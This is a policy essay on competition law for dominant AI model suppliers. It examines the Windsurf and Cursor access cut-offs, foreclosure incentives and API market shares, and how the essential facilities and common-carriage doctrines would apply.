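# Access, interoperability and common-carrier duties for dominant AI companies

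## What an access duty is, and what happened to Windsurf

An access duty is a legal obligation to let others use a product, network or facility on regulated terms. Governments have placed such duties on railways, telephone companies, patent owners and makers of phone operating systems, mostly where one company controlled something that its competitors or customers could not easily get elsewhere. The company keeps its property but loses some control over who uses it and on what terms. Several American policy writers now argue for similar duties on companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Thousands of businesses build products on those models, and many of them buy access from a company that also competes with them, as the startup Windsurf did in 2025.

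### The Windsurf cut-off

Windsurf sold a program for writing code with the help of an AI agent. By default, the agent ran on a version of Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, that Windsurf had trained further. Windsurf paid to use Claude through an API (application programming interface), which lets outside developers send requests to a model. *AI Neutrality*, a Vanderbilt University policy paper (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), reports that the startup had annualised revenue of $100 million by April 2025.

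That month Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic's chief competitor, was in talks to buy Windsurf. On 5 May it reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy the company for about $3 billion, though Reuters noted that the deal had not closed (*OpenAI agrees to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, Bloomberg News reports*, 2025).

The cut-off came four weeks later. Windsurf described it on 3 June in a statement now on the website of its later owner, Cognition, as *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025). Windsurf said Anthropic was ending nearly all of its direct capacity for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet Thinking, with less than a week's notice. Windsurf could buy some Claude capacity from other companies that run the models on their servers, but not enough to meet demand. It therefore ended direct access for free and trial users, who now needed their own API key to use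 Claude, and cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to attract users to it. Windsurf said it had been "continuously willing to pay for the capacity".

Windsurf was already getting worse treatment than its competitors. It had no direct access to the newer Claude 4 models when they came out and still had none in June. The American Bazaar contrasted its position with that of other coding tools such as Cursor and Devin.

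Anthropic gave its reasons publicly. A spokesperson said the company was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". On 5 June Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told a conference audience that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports that Kaplan also cited a shortage of computing capacity, which Anthropic was working to relieve with new infrastructure from Amazon.

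Then the purchase fell through. OpenAI's exclusive negotiating period expired, and on 11 July, Fortune (2025) reported, Google made its own deal. Google hired Windsurf's founders and some of their colleagues and licensed the company's technology for about $2.4 billion, without taking a stake, according to Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025). Three days later Cognition, the maker of Devin, bought what remained. The first asset listed in its note to staff, published in *Cognition's acquisition of Windsurf* (Wu, 2025), was the Windsurf product, "now with full access to the latest Claude models". By 16 July all paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. "We're friends with Anthropic again," Windsurf's interim chief executive said in a video quoted by VentureBeat. The product still exists as Devin Desktop, the name Cognition gave it in June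 2026.

It is hard to say how much harm the cut-off did. Wu put Windsurf's annualised revenue at $82 million in July, below the April figure, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. Some frustrated users left for competing tools. There is little sign that the cut-off caused the sale to OpenAI to fail. Ramzanali and Rajan attribute that failure partly to Windsurf's worries about OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft.

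Kaplan gave two reasons for Anthropic's cutting Windsurf's direct access, rivalry with OpenAI and scarce capacity. Critics add that Windsurf competed with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The events of July favour rivalry with OpenAI as the explanation. Under Cognition, Windsurf still competed with Claude Code and still needed a lot of computing capacity, yet direct access returned within five days of OpenAI's bid ending. Scarcity may have played some part, since Anthropic was adding capacity during those weeks. Windsurf regained access because it changed owners, without an order from any court or regulator.

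Much the same thing happened a year later to Cursor, a larger coding tool. On 14 August 2026, Cursor announced that SpaceX, which also owns the developer of the Grok models, had completed its purchase of the company (Cursor, 2026). Within about two weeks, OpenAI said it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). This time the customer had about eleven weeks' notice and a very rich parent company. By 3 December, OpenAI had reversed its decision to cut off Cursor, now called Grok Build, under a new agreement with SpaceX (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*). A customer with enough bargaining power can therefore sometimes negotiate to regain access, though Windsurf had to wait for a different buyer.

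### The supply chain, and why a supplier might shut out its customers

Ramzanali and Rajan describe the AI industry as a stack of four layers: chips at the bottom, then cloud computing, models and applications. ChatGPT is an application that runs on OpenAI's GPT models, which OpenAI trained largely on Nvidia chips in Microsoft's data centres. Each layer depends on the ones beneath it, so Windsurf, as an application, depended on the other three.

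Many of the companies involved work at several layers, which economists call vertical integration. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each design chips, run clouds, offer models and control important applications. OpenAI and Anthropic began with models and moved up into applications. They have also taken billions in investment from companies at lower layers, with Microsoft and Nvidia investing in both, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic.

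A vertically integrated supplier can practise foreclosure, which means shutting rivals out of a market by denying, degrading or overpricing an input they need. Besides refusing access outright, a model company can answer a rival's requests more slowly, set tighter usage limits, charge more, or hold back a new model for a few weeks. An outsider would struggle to tell some of these tactics from ordinary congestion.

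A supplier's motive for cutting off a customer comes from its own competing product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model company earns $10 a month from each person who uses its model through an independent coding tool and $25 from each person who uses its own tool. If it cuts off an independent tool with 100 users, it gives up $1,000 a month, so it comes out ahead if more than 40 of those users move to its own product. If the independent tool offers models from several companies, most users may pick another model and stay, and cutting off the tool then loses money. If users instead move to a second independent tool that runs on the same supplier's model, the supplier keeps most of its income. A Windsurf user who left for Cursor, for example, could keep using Claude there. A supplier therefore loses much less money by cutting off one customer than by cutting off all of them, which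 is why so many access duties forbid discrimination as well as outright refusal.

An investment can create the same motive as a product. OpenAI's startup fund has invested in Harvey, a legal tool that uses OpenAI's models. Ramzanali and Rajan see no current legal barrier to OpenAI favouring Harvey over other legal startups, but they do not show that it has done so.

A respectable case on the other side is that a company that builds both the model and the tool can fit them to each other, and that a supplier ordinarily wants its customers to thrive because they then buy more. Even Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), who call for a ban on unjust discrimination in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, do not object to model companies building applications. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) estimates that yearly spending on the AI labs' own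 coding agents rose from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, reaching about 70% of the market. Spending on everyone else's coding tools still grew 2.9 times, to $10 billion, so independent toolmakers are losing share very fast but, at least so far, still gaining revenue.

### Who sells access to models

Foreclosure hurts only if customers have nowhere else to go, so it matters a good deal how concentrated the model layer is. Policy papers usually quote figures from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm. In late 2025 it estimated that Anthropic had 40% of business spending on model APIs, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. In its November 2026 edition, Anthropic has 55%, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. The three companies' combined share rose from 88% to 95%.

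Menlo's new report draws on a survey of nearly 400 American business decision-makers (岳, 2026, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*). Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so a figure from another source would be useful. Vercel, a company that routes developers' requests to models from many labs, publishes data on the traffic through its gateway. Anthropic took 65.1% of spending there in July 2026, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue*. Although this covers only one gateway, Menlo's stake does not seem to have inflated Anthropic's share in its report.

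Anthropic's share is smaller when measured by use instead of spending. Models process text in small units called tokens, and Anthropic handled only 30% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway that July. Given its share of spending, its average price per token was more than four times that of the other labs combined. Much of the remaining use goes to open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model for others to download and run. These had 56% of Vercel's tokens in August but 14% of estimated spending, according to *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). On OpenRouter, a similar service, they reached 78% of tokens in late November, while closed models still received nearly three-quarters of spending, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Menlo Ventures finds far less open-weight use among large businesses, at 19% of usage and 4% of spending.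 Part of the difference is surely because developers who sign up for a routing service tend to be those who like to switch models.

Cheap substitutes exist for much of the work. But customers who could pay a fraction of the price still pay for Claude, which suggests that they do not consider the alternatives as good for their hardest tasks, the same tasks that a coding tool sells help with.

The market leader has also changed since the end of 2023, when OpenAI had about half of API spending. Opponents of regulation argue that the constant threat of a better model stops any leader from abusing its position. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that the result may be a "serial monopoly", in which each company exploits its customers while it leads. The market shares are consistent with both views, since the leader changed while the combined share of the top three grew. But the prospect of a new leader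 next year does little to help a startup with five days' notice of losing access.

### From disclosure to breakup

Governments worried about a supplier in this position can respond in several ways. The mildest is a disclosure rule, which requires the supplier to publish its terms or report whom it has cut off and why. This would have done little for Windsurf, because Anthropic publicly explained its decision within days. A required notice period would have helped more.

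An access duty goes further and would have required Anthropic to keep supplying Windsurf, on terms comparable to those it gave Cursor, unless it had a reason that the law accepts. Anthropic would still have owned Claude and Claude Code and decided what to build next, but it would have lost the freedom businesses normally have to turn a customer away or treat one customer worse than another.

Structural separation forbids the owner of a bottleneck (an input that downstream firms need and can get from only one or a few suppliers) to compete with the firms that depend on it. Under such a rule Anthropic could sell Claude or run a coding agent, but not both. Separation removes the owner's motive to shut out those firms, whereas an access duty leaves the motive in place and needs somebody to police the owner's conduct. But separation would not have removed the reason Kaplan gave, because Anthropic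 and OpenAI would still have been rivals in models, and Anthropic would still have found it odd to supply a company that OpenAI was about to own. An access duty, though a milder remedy, could cover a refusal made for that reason.

Breakup is the most drastic response. A court or legislature orders a particular company to split up or sell one of its businesses. Imposing separation on an already integrated company has nearly the same effect, but a breakup happens only once, and the new companies can still refuse customers unless another rule prevents it.

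### Five forms of access duty

Access duties come in five main legal forms. The essential facilities doctrine, part of competition law, can require a dominant firm to share an asset that rivals cannot do without or reasonably duplicate. Common carriage requires a business to serve anyone who asks, without unreasonable discrimination. Unbundling requires a network owner to rent separate parts of its network to competitors. FRAND licensing requires an owner, usually of patents, to license on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. An interoperability order requires a company to open the interfaces, functions or data that let other firms' products work with its own.

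| Form | Who owes the duty | To whom | What the owner must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential facilities | A dominant firm, after a court or competition authority rules against it | Rivals that need the asset | Use of the asset on reasonable terms |
| Common carriage | Every firm in a trade that the law designates | Anyone who asks and will pay | Service without unreasonable discrimination |
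| Unbundling | An established network owner that a regulator names | Competing service providers | Separate parts of the network, usually at a regulated price |
| FRAND licensing | An owner that has promised such terms, or must offer them by order | Firms that need the licence to make their products | A licence on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms |
| Interoperability | A platform or product owner that a law or order covers | Makers of competing or complementary products | Working interfaces, functions or data |

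Windsurf would have fared differently under each duty. Under the essential facilities doctrine, it would have had to show that it could not do without Claude, but it had itself called Gemini 2.5 Pro "a strong alternative". A common-carriage rule would have been easier to meet. The questions would have been whether Windsurf was ready to pay and whether Anthropic had a reasonable ground for treating it worse than Cursor, so the argument would have been about Kaplan's two reasons, the link to OpenAI and the shortage of computing capacity. Unbundling and FRAND licensing deal largely with price and terms, which do not seem to have been in dispute. An interoperability order would not have done much by itself, because Windsurf's software already worked with Claude and the problem was that Anthropic had stopped selling it the capacity.

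## Essential facilities: when a dominant firm must deal with a rival

Anthropic could cut Windsurf off because the law normally lets a business choose its customers. In *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004) (*Trinko*), the U.S. Supreme Court quoted a 1919 statement of the American rule that a private trader may "exercise his own independent discretion as to parties with whom he will deal". Even a monopolist has this freedom. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against monopolisation, lets a company hold a monopoly and charge monopoly prices. A company breaks it only by using anticompetitive conduct to gain or keep that power, and refusing to deal with a rival seldom counts. The essential facilities doctrine is an attempt to define when such a refusal should count.

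### Bridges, power lines and ski lifts

The idea goes back to *Terminal Railroad* (1912). A group of railway companies had gained control of two bridges and a ferry company, the only ways across the Mississippi at St. Louis. The government wanted the Supreme Court to break up the group, but the Court instead ordered it to let competing railways use the crossings on fair terms. *The Essential Facilities Doctrine in the Digital Economy* (Guggenberger, 2021) explains that the Court told the group to work out those terms with its competitors, rather than setting them itself, and threatened to break it up if it failed to.

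*Terminal Railroad* concerned several companies acting together, which American law treats more severely than a refusal by one. In *Otter Tail* (1973), a single electricity company, Otter Tail Power, carried power over its lines for some customers but refused to carry it for towns that wanted to replace Otter Tail with their own municipal suppliers. The Supreme Court held that this violated section 2.

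Lower courts gave the doctrine its name. A federal appeals court first relied on it by name in 1977, in a dispute over a football stadium in Washington. In 1983 another appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, turned it into a general test in *MCI v. AT&T*. MCI, a competing telephone company, needed to connect to AT&T's local networks, and AT&T refused. Under the court's test, a competitor that wants access must show four things:

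1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. The competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist has denied the competitor the use of it.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

The Seventh Circuit later added that the fourth element covers any legitimate business reason for refusing.

The Supreme Court's leading case, *Aspen Skiing* (1985), does not rest on this test. Ski Co. owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and a smaller company, Highlands, owned the fourth. In most years from 1962, skiers could buy a six-day ticket valid on all the mountains, and the owners usually divided the revenue according to how much skiers used each mountain. In the four seasons to 1977, Highlands' share ranged from 13.2% to 18.5%. For the 1978–79 season, Ski Co. offered Highlands a fixed 12.5%. One of Ski Co.'s directors later told a Highlands official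 that he had argued for "an offer that [it] could not accept".

Highlands rejected the offer, and the joint ticket ended. Ski Co. then refused to sell Highlands any lift tickets, even at full retail price, so Highlands could not assemble its own package. Highlands' share of the Aspen market fell from 20.5% to 11% in four years. A jury found damages of $2.5 million, which the trial court tripled, as antitrust law allows.

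The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the verdict. Ski Co. had ended a voluntary arrangement that presumably made money and had turned down sales at its own price. A jury could reasonably conclude that the company was giving up short-term income to weaken a competitor in the long run.

*Trinko* narrowed this reasoning. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required Verizon to share its New York telephone network with competitors. Many of the competitors' orders went unfilled, and regulators made Verizon pay $3 million to the Treasury and $10 million to the competitors. A law firm that bought its telephone service from one of the competitors then sued Verizon under the Sherman Act and lost. The Court placed *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability and distinguished it on three grounds. Verizon had never dealt with its rivals voluntarily. It was reluctant to sell at a regulated, cost-based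 price, whereas Ski Co. had refused to sell to its rival even at retail price. And Verizon did not sell the services in question to the public, whereas Ski Co. sold lift tickets to anyone.

The Court also said that it had never recognised an essential facilities doctrine, and it neither adopted nor rejected one. The *MCI* test therefore survives in the lower courts, but they have used it so little that, according to Guggenberger, they have all but abandoned access rights based on antitrust law. In 2020, reports by both Democrats and Republicans in the House of Representatives called for reviving the doctrine.

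### The European conditions

European law is easier on the firm that wants access, at least when the dominant firm built the asset for others to use. The rules come from decisions under Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which forbids the abuse of a dominant position. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026) collect them. The Commission adopted the guidelines on 3 September 2026 and has withdrawn its 2009 guidance, according to its page *Application of Article 102 TFEU* (2026). The guidelines do not bind the European courts, which may read the treaty differently.

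A dominant firm that developed an asset solely for its own use has the most protection. It may refuse to share unless the conditions of *Bronner* (1998) hold. In that case an Austrian newspaper publisher wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network, and the Court of Justice set conditions that the publisher had little hope of meeting:

1. The asset is indispensable to the firm that asks for it.
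2. The refusal is capable of eliminating all effective competition from that firm.
3. The refusal has no objective justification.

An asset is indispensable only if no one could realistically duplicate it, no other source offers an equivalent, and the rival needs it to enter the market or remain viable there. Even a less advantageous substitute normally defeats the claim. A refusal to deal can meet the second condition, the elimination of effective competition, even if a rival survives in a few niches.

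If the asset is intellectual property, a firm seeking access must usually meet a further condition. In *IMS Health* (2004), the Court of Justice required that the refusal prevent a new product that consumers might want, and a firm that essentially wanted to copy the owner's product did not qualify. In *Microsoft* (2007), Microsoft had withheld information that competing server software needed to work with Windows. The EU's General Court accepted that a refusal could be abusive if it limited technical development, a looser requirement than blocking a particular new product. The Commission now combines the two tests, treating a refusal as limiting technical development if it prevents the firm seeking access from making something the owner does not offer, even if the new product would compete with the owner's.

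### Android Auto and platforms built for others

In 2018 the Italian energy company Enel launched JuicePass, an app for finding and reserving charging points for electric cars. Enel asked Google to make it work with Android Auto, which puts phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, saying at first that it had templates only for media and messaging apps, and later citing security and the need to ration its engineering resources. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million, and an Italian court hearing Google's appeal asked the Court of Justice how to apply *Bronner*.

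Google would probably have won under the old conditions, since charging apps were growing without Android Auto. But according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), Enel did not need to prove that the platform was indispensable. Google had developed it for other companies to use, so an order to admit one more app was less of a threat to its property rights and incentive to invest. It was enough that Android Auto made the app more attractive to consumers and that the refusal could hinder competition. Google could still refuse if access would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or if it was technically impossible. Otherwise it had to write the missing template within a reasonable time, and it could charge an appropriate fee. The Italian court then ruled against Google, partly because an internal document suggested that it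 had refused because of a general policy, not for security reasons.

The legal analysis *A Landmark Judgment in the Refusal to Deal Doctrine* objects that this leaves *Bronner* almost no role in digital markets, since nearly every platform relies on third parties. It also points out that a platform's purpose can change. The first iPhone, in 2007, ran no third-party apps. The analysis would limit the ruling to digital platforms, and perhaps to the most dominant of them. The Commission's guidelines instead apply the rule more broadly, to any "input" built for third parties, a term that covers services, data and intellectual property.

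Under the guidelines, the *Bronner* conditions also do not apply when a dominant firm disrupts supply to an existing customer that competes with it, a situation much like Windsurf's. This exception requires that the customer has followed normal commercial practice and placed ordinary orders.

### Windsurf under both tests

Windsurf would have failed the first element of the *MCI* test because Anthropic was not a monopolist in 2025. Menlo Ventures estimated late that year that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on model APIs, and OpenAI and Google sold comparable models.

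Windsurf would also have failed the second element. It could hardly have trained its own frontier model, but it could buy access to one elsewhere, as it did from Google. The third element, denial of access, is a closer question because Windsurf lost most but not all of its Claude capacity. Anthropic's quick return to direct supply in July suggests that supply had been feasible, which is the fourth element. But that element also allows for business justifications, so Anthropic could have cited both reasons Kaplan gave, scarce capacity and rivalry with OpenAI.

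*Aspen Skiing* fits the facts better. Anthropic ended a voluntary arrangement with a customer willing to pay for a product it kept selling to others. None of the three grounds on which the Court distinguished Verizon's case would help Anthropic. But Windsurf would have lacked evidence that Anthropic had a monopoly or gave up income by refusing to supply it. Ski Co. gave up income when it refused to sell Highlands tickets. If Anthropic was short of capacity, it could have sold Windsurf's share to another customer at the same price and lost nothing. A supplier can therefore use a shortage to choose which competitor goes without, and its refusal can still look innocent.

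In Europe, Windsurf would probably not have needed to meet the *Bronner* conditions, because Anthropic built its API for outside developers and Windsurf was an existing customer that competed with Claude Code. Windsurf would have failed those conditions, because Gemini was a substitute, even if a less advantageous one, and Windsurf stayed in business. If a court had applied the extra condition for intellectual property, Windsurf might have met it by arguing that a coding tool offering several companies' models is a different product from one built around Claude.

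Dominance is the difficult element to prove in Europe. The European Commission treats a share of 50% or more, held over a sustained period, as sufficient evidence of dominance in all but exceptional cases, and considers dominance generally unlikely below 40%. Anthropic's share was near 40% in 2025. Menlo's latest estimate puts it at 55%, so a similar cut-off of access today would make a much more serious case. Anthropic would reply that a high share may not last in fast-growing markets with short innovation cycles, as the Commission accepts, and that OpenAI led this market as recently as 2023. Menlo's figures also come from American buyers, and a European authority would have to define and measure its own market.

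If Anthropic were dominant, it would have to prove its reasons for the refusal. The Commission rejects justifications based solely on the dominant firm's own commercial interests, and Kaplan's remark that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI sounds like such a justification. Documented evidence of a capacity shortage would be more persuasive, but Anthropic would still need to explain why Windsurf had to bear the shortage when Cursor did not.

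### If one model led by a year

If one company's model could do programming work that no other model would match for a year, Windsurf would have a stronger case under both tests, though perhaps not enough to win.

An American court might now accept that the supplier is a monopolist and that its customers have no reasonable alternative. But competitors would eventually duplicate the model, and the *MCI* test does not specify how soon they must be able to do so for the claim to fail. The supplier also has a good defense in *Trinko*, where the Court said that the chance to charge monopoly prices, "at least for a short period", is what attracts talented people and risky investment in the first place. A judge who agreed would see the year's lead as the ordinary reward for building a better model.

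Whether the *Bronner* conditions were met, if they applied, would depend on what Windsurf's own customers did. Last year's model and competitors' current ones are all imperfect substitutes, and a less advantageous substitute is normally enough to defeat the claim, provided the firm could remain viable with it. If programmers would accept a weaker model at a lower price, the leading model is not indispensable. It probably is indispensable if most of them would leave within weeks, because European law considers the time needed to duplicate an asset, and a startup cannot wait a year for competitors to catch up. Current buying patterns give some support to both answers, since many developers make do with cheap open-weight models while others pay far more for Claude.

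A worse problem for Windsurf is that the lead would end long before the case did. Italy's authority opened its Android Auto investigation in May 2019, and the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025. Highlands lost the joint ticket in 1978, and the Supreme Court did not rule until 1985. Authorities can act faster through interim orders, as Italy's did in 2025 over AI chatbots on WhatsApp, and the prospect of fines or triple damages may deter some refusals. But for a startup whose supplier gives it five days' notice, an ordinary judgment comes too late to restore access while it still matters.

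The European rule also gives companies a reason to keep their best models to themselves. A company that builds a model solely for its own coding agent and never sells it would keep the full protection of *Bronner*, while a company that sells the model and later cuts off a customer would not. It is also unclear whether each new model counts as a separate asset. A developer with a long-standing API might argue that its latest model was never meant for outsiders, while a customer would say that the API as a whole was built for them.

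### Investment, price-setting and collusion

The antitrust scholar Phillip Areeda did much to make American judges reluctant to force companies to share. In 1989 he called the essential facility an "epithet in need of limiting principles". In *Trinko* the Supreme Court adopted his view that judges should not order a company to deal with a rival unless they can explain the duty and properly supervise it. The Court said forced sharing may discourage investment by the monopolist, its rivals or both. It also said that sharing makes courts act as central planners who set prices and quantities, and makes competitors negotiate with each other, which may help them collude.

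Guggenberger argues that much of the case against the doctrine rests on "persistent myths". He says the Chicago School, the economic movement behind the doctrine's decline, cared almost solely about rewarding innovation and neglected competition in adjacent and future markets. *Deconstructing Trinko* (2024) makes the related argument that the *Trinko* ruling defers too much to a monopolist's choice of customers.

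Guggenberger attacks the single monopoly profit theorem, which holds that a monopolist gains nothing by excluding the firms that depend on it. If a model company earns more from each user of its own coding tool than from each user of an independent one, then according to the theorem it need not cut off the independent tool to get the extra money. It can raise its API price until both kinds of user are equally profitable, and let the better tool win. Guggenberger calls the theorem an exception that has become a rule. It seems to fit coding tools badly, because an independent tool that offers several companies' models makes it easy for users to switch, which holds down the price of every model. A model company can therefore gain from the tool's disappearance in a way the theorem doesn't account for.

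The investment objection is stronger, since a lab that expects to share every success has less reason to spend billions on the next model. How much less depends on the price. A lab that must sell access at its normal API rate still earns money from every customer, and Anthropic already chooses to sell to most of its customers on those terms. An order to sell at cost would discourage investment more, as would an order that let competing labs rely on Claude and postpone building their own models. Evidence from industries that have had access duties is needed to tell whether those duties have reduced investment in practice.

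Guggenberger argues that critics who doubt courts can run such a scheme exaggerate the difficulty, weigh errors unevenly and disregard the alternatives. The older cases give him some support. In *Terminal Railroad* the Court obtained fair terms without writing them itself. In *Aspen Skiing* the obvious benchmarks were Ski Co.'s own retail price and the revenue split the two companies had used for years. Model companies publish price lists, so a court could order one to serve Windsurf at the listed price without calculating a price itself.

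Other terms would be harder for a court to set than price, however. Windsurf complained about capacity and about having to wait for Claude 4 while other toolmakers had it. A judge who ordered equal treatment would need to decide how much capacity each customer should get in a shortage, how fast responses should be, and how soon after launch a new model must be available. The answers would change with every release. Areeda thought courts should not attempt this kind of daily supervision, and here he seems to be right. But he was contrasting judges with regulatory agencies, so his argument is more against having courts enforce access duties than against the duties themselves. In *Trinko*, regulators had already found Verizon's failures, penalised them and set up regular reporting before the Supreme Court heard the case.

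Collusion is the least worrying of the three objections when the customer is an independent startup, which has little to collude about. It becomes more serious when a competing lab buys the customer. If OpenAI had completed its purchase of Windsurf, a duty to deal would have required Anthropic and OpenAI to discuss the price and supply of Claude. A published price that applies to everyone would leave them less to discuss, but large customers also negotiate over capacity.

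### The case for a strict standard

Zapata Sevilla, in *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets* (2024), wants authorities to order access only rarely, but he accepts more of the case for intervention than most sceptics do. He expects general-purpose models to become platforms on which other businesses build, and he expects the market for them to concentrate. He also accepts that denying access to an essential model can be an abuse.

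He bases this on a theory by the economist and lawyer Nicolas Petit that the largest technology companies hold monopolies in their core markets but compete fiercely to win new ones. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, for example, allowed it to attack Google's search business. On this view, companies invest in better models partly because they hope to expand into applications. Profits from successful expansions must also cover losses on failures such as Windows Phone and Google Plus. An authority that forces a successful company to share sees the new competition straight away, but it may not notice the investments that companies decide not to make as a result.

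Zapata Sevilla would relax *Bronner*'s indispensability requirement, which he concedes may be too demanding in digital markets, where no physical or legal barrier prevents someone from creating an alternative. He would instead make it harder to show that a refusal is unjustified. Authorities would look for objective signs of intent, such as the sacrifice of short-term profit in *Aspen Skiing*, and would find an abuse only where excluding competition is the sole explanation for the refusal. He also opposes access rules set in advance by regulation. Once such rules exist, European courts no longer require indispensability, and telecommunications rules that were meant to be temporary have kept expanding for more than twenty years. He would rather encourage voluntary access through standard contracts.

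The Court of Justice decided Android Auto six months after Zapata Sevilla's article appeared. It did relax the indispensability requirement, but it did not make the requirements for justification any stricter for the firm seeking access. The Commission's guidelines require the dominant firm to prove its justification, whereas Zapata Sevilla would require the authority to rule out every innocent explanation. His argument is more convincing for a market where several companies still compete than for one that a single company has won. Model companies are still competing, although Menlo estimates that three of them receive nearly all business API spending.

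His test would be very hard for any customer to pass. Windsurf would certainly have failed it, because Anthropic could point to its capacity shortage. While computing capacity remains scarce, almost any model company could give the same reason, even if its main purpose was to get rid of a competitor.

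## Common carriage: the duty to serve all customers alike

If Anthropic had been a common carrier, Windsurf would not have needed to prove that Anthropic dominated a market or that Claude was indispensable. A common carrier has a duty to serve because of the kind of business it is in, whatever its market share.

*Common Carriage's Domain* (Yoo, 2018) treats three requirements of American telecommunications law as the core of the duty. A carrier must provide service "upon reasonable request", its charges must be "just and reasonable", and it may not practise "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between customers. It can still charge more for a service that costs more to provide, or turn away someone who won't pay, but it must treat similar customers alike.

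Under the essential facilities doctrine, a court examines how a monopolist has treated a rival. Common carriage applies to a line of business, so a carrier owes the duty from its first day, even if it has never mistreated anyone. The duty also protects every customer, including those that are not rivals. A law firm that uses Claude to check contracts does not compete with Anthropic, so the essential facilities doctrine would give it little help. If Anthropic were a common carrier, it would owe the firm the same service as any other customer.

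The ban on discrimination is weaker without the rule on prices. Suppose a model company must charge every coding tool the same price, including its own, but can choose that price. It could set the price so high that independent tools lose money. Its own tool would lose money on paper too, but the company would be paying itself. A ban on discrimination alone would therefore have protected Windsurf quite well from being treated worse than Cursor, but poorly in competition with Anthropic's own Claude Code. Telephone regulators tried to deal with this problem through wholesale price rules.

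### From innkeepers to broadband

English common law once placed special duties on many trades that "held out" to serve the public, meaning they offered their services to people in general. In time, only innkeepers and common carriers still had those duties. Ray explains in *Off the Rails* (2024) that judges worried that innkeepers and carriers could easily exploit travellers and shippers. Both trades had to accept everyone who applied and were strictly liable for the safety of customers' goods. A customer whom a carrier turned away could sue without relying on a statute.

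Courts later imposed similar duties on companies that had accepted a privilege from the state, such as a legal monopoly, public money or the power to take private land. They saw this as a bargain in which the company had to serve the public without favouritism in return for the privilege. Railways had the duty on both grounds, because they offered to carry anyone's goods and had used the state's power to take land for their tracks. Telegraph companies had it only on the second ground, because the Supreme Court decided they did not carry property.

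*Munn v. Illinois* (1876) loosened these limits. The Supreme Court upheld Illinois's cap on grain warehouse prices, reasoning that owners who devote their property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept public control. Ray complains that this took the doctrine "off the rails", because the public has an interest in nearly every business. In 1934 the Court gave up on the phrase "affected with a public interest", saying there was "no closed class or category" of such businesses. Legislatures could then regulate almost any trade, but the phrase no longer helped anyone decide which trades should be carriers.

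Congress had meanwhile begun naming carriers industry by industry, starting with railways in the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887. It added oil pipelines in 1906 and telegraph and telephone companies in 1910. The Communications Act of 1934 created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to supervise communications carriers.

Net neutrality rules forbid internet providers to block or slow down particular websites. The long dispute over these rules was about whether the providers were common carriers. Under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, a company is a common carrier only to the extent that it provides a "telecommunications service" rather than an "information service". The FCC classified broadband as an information service for years, changed it to a telecommunications service in 2015, reversed that decision in 2018 and restored it in 2024. A federal appeals court upheld both the 2015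 and the 2018 decisions, because judges then had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law.

The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024. On 2 January 2025, the Sixth Circuit struck down the latest rules in *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), holding that broadband is an information service under the best reading of the Act. State net neutrality laws remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality*.

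The ruling leaves the FCC almost no room to regulate AI models as carriers. Telecommunications means sending information of the user's choosing "without change in the form or content". An information service offers capabilities such as "generating", "transforming" or "processing" information, which fairly describes what a model does. The judges had to argue at length that broadband was an information service, but they listed "machine learning capabilities" among the services that everyone already agreed were information services. A federal carriage duty for models would therefore need a new law, which Ramzanali and Rajan propose.

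Such a law would not have to copy telephone regulation in full. The FCC's 2024 rules, for example, left out price regulation, and the agency said it was waiving "the bulk" of the requirements that normally apply to carriers.

### Who counts as a carrier?

Congress can impose common-carrier duties on an industry by naming it in a statute, as it did with railways. Tests of carrier status still matter because courts may apply the common law without a statute, and because a legislature needs a reason to choose one industry over another.

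The most traditional test is whether a company holds itself out to serve the public. In two 1976 decisions, a federal appeals court said that a carrier undertakes to "carry for all people indifferently", and that a business is not a carrier if it makes "individualized decisions" about whom to serve and on what terms. Anthropic fits both descriptions. Any developer can open an account and pay the published price, but large customers negotiate over capacity, and everyone must accept terms that rule out certain uses. Judges have disagreed about whether such terms matter. In litigation over social media, Judge Andrew Oldham of the Fifth Circuit thought platforms served the public because they offered everyone the same terms. The Eleventh Circuit thought they did not, because they enforced those terms by making decisions about particular users and posts.

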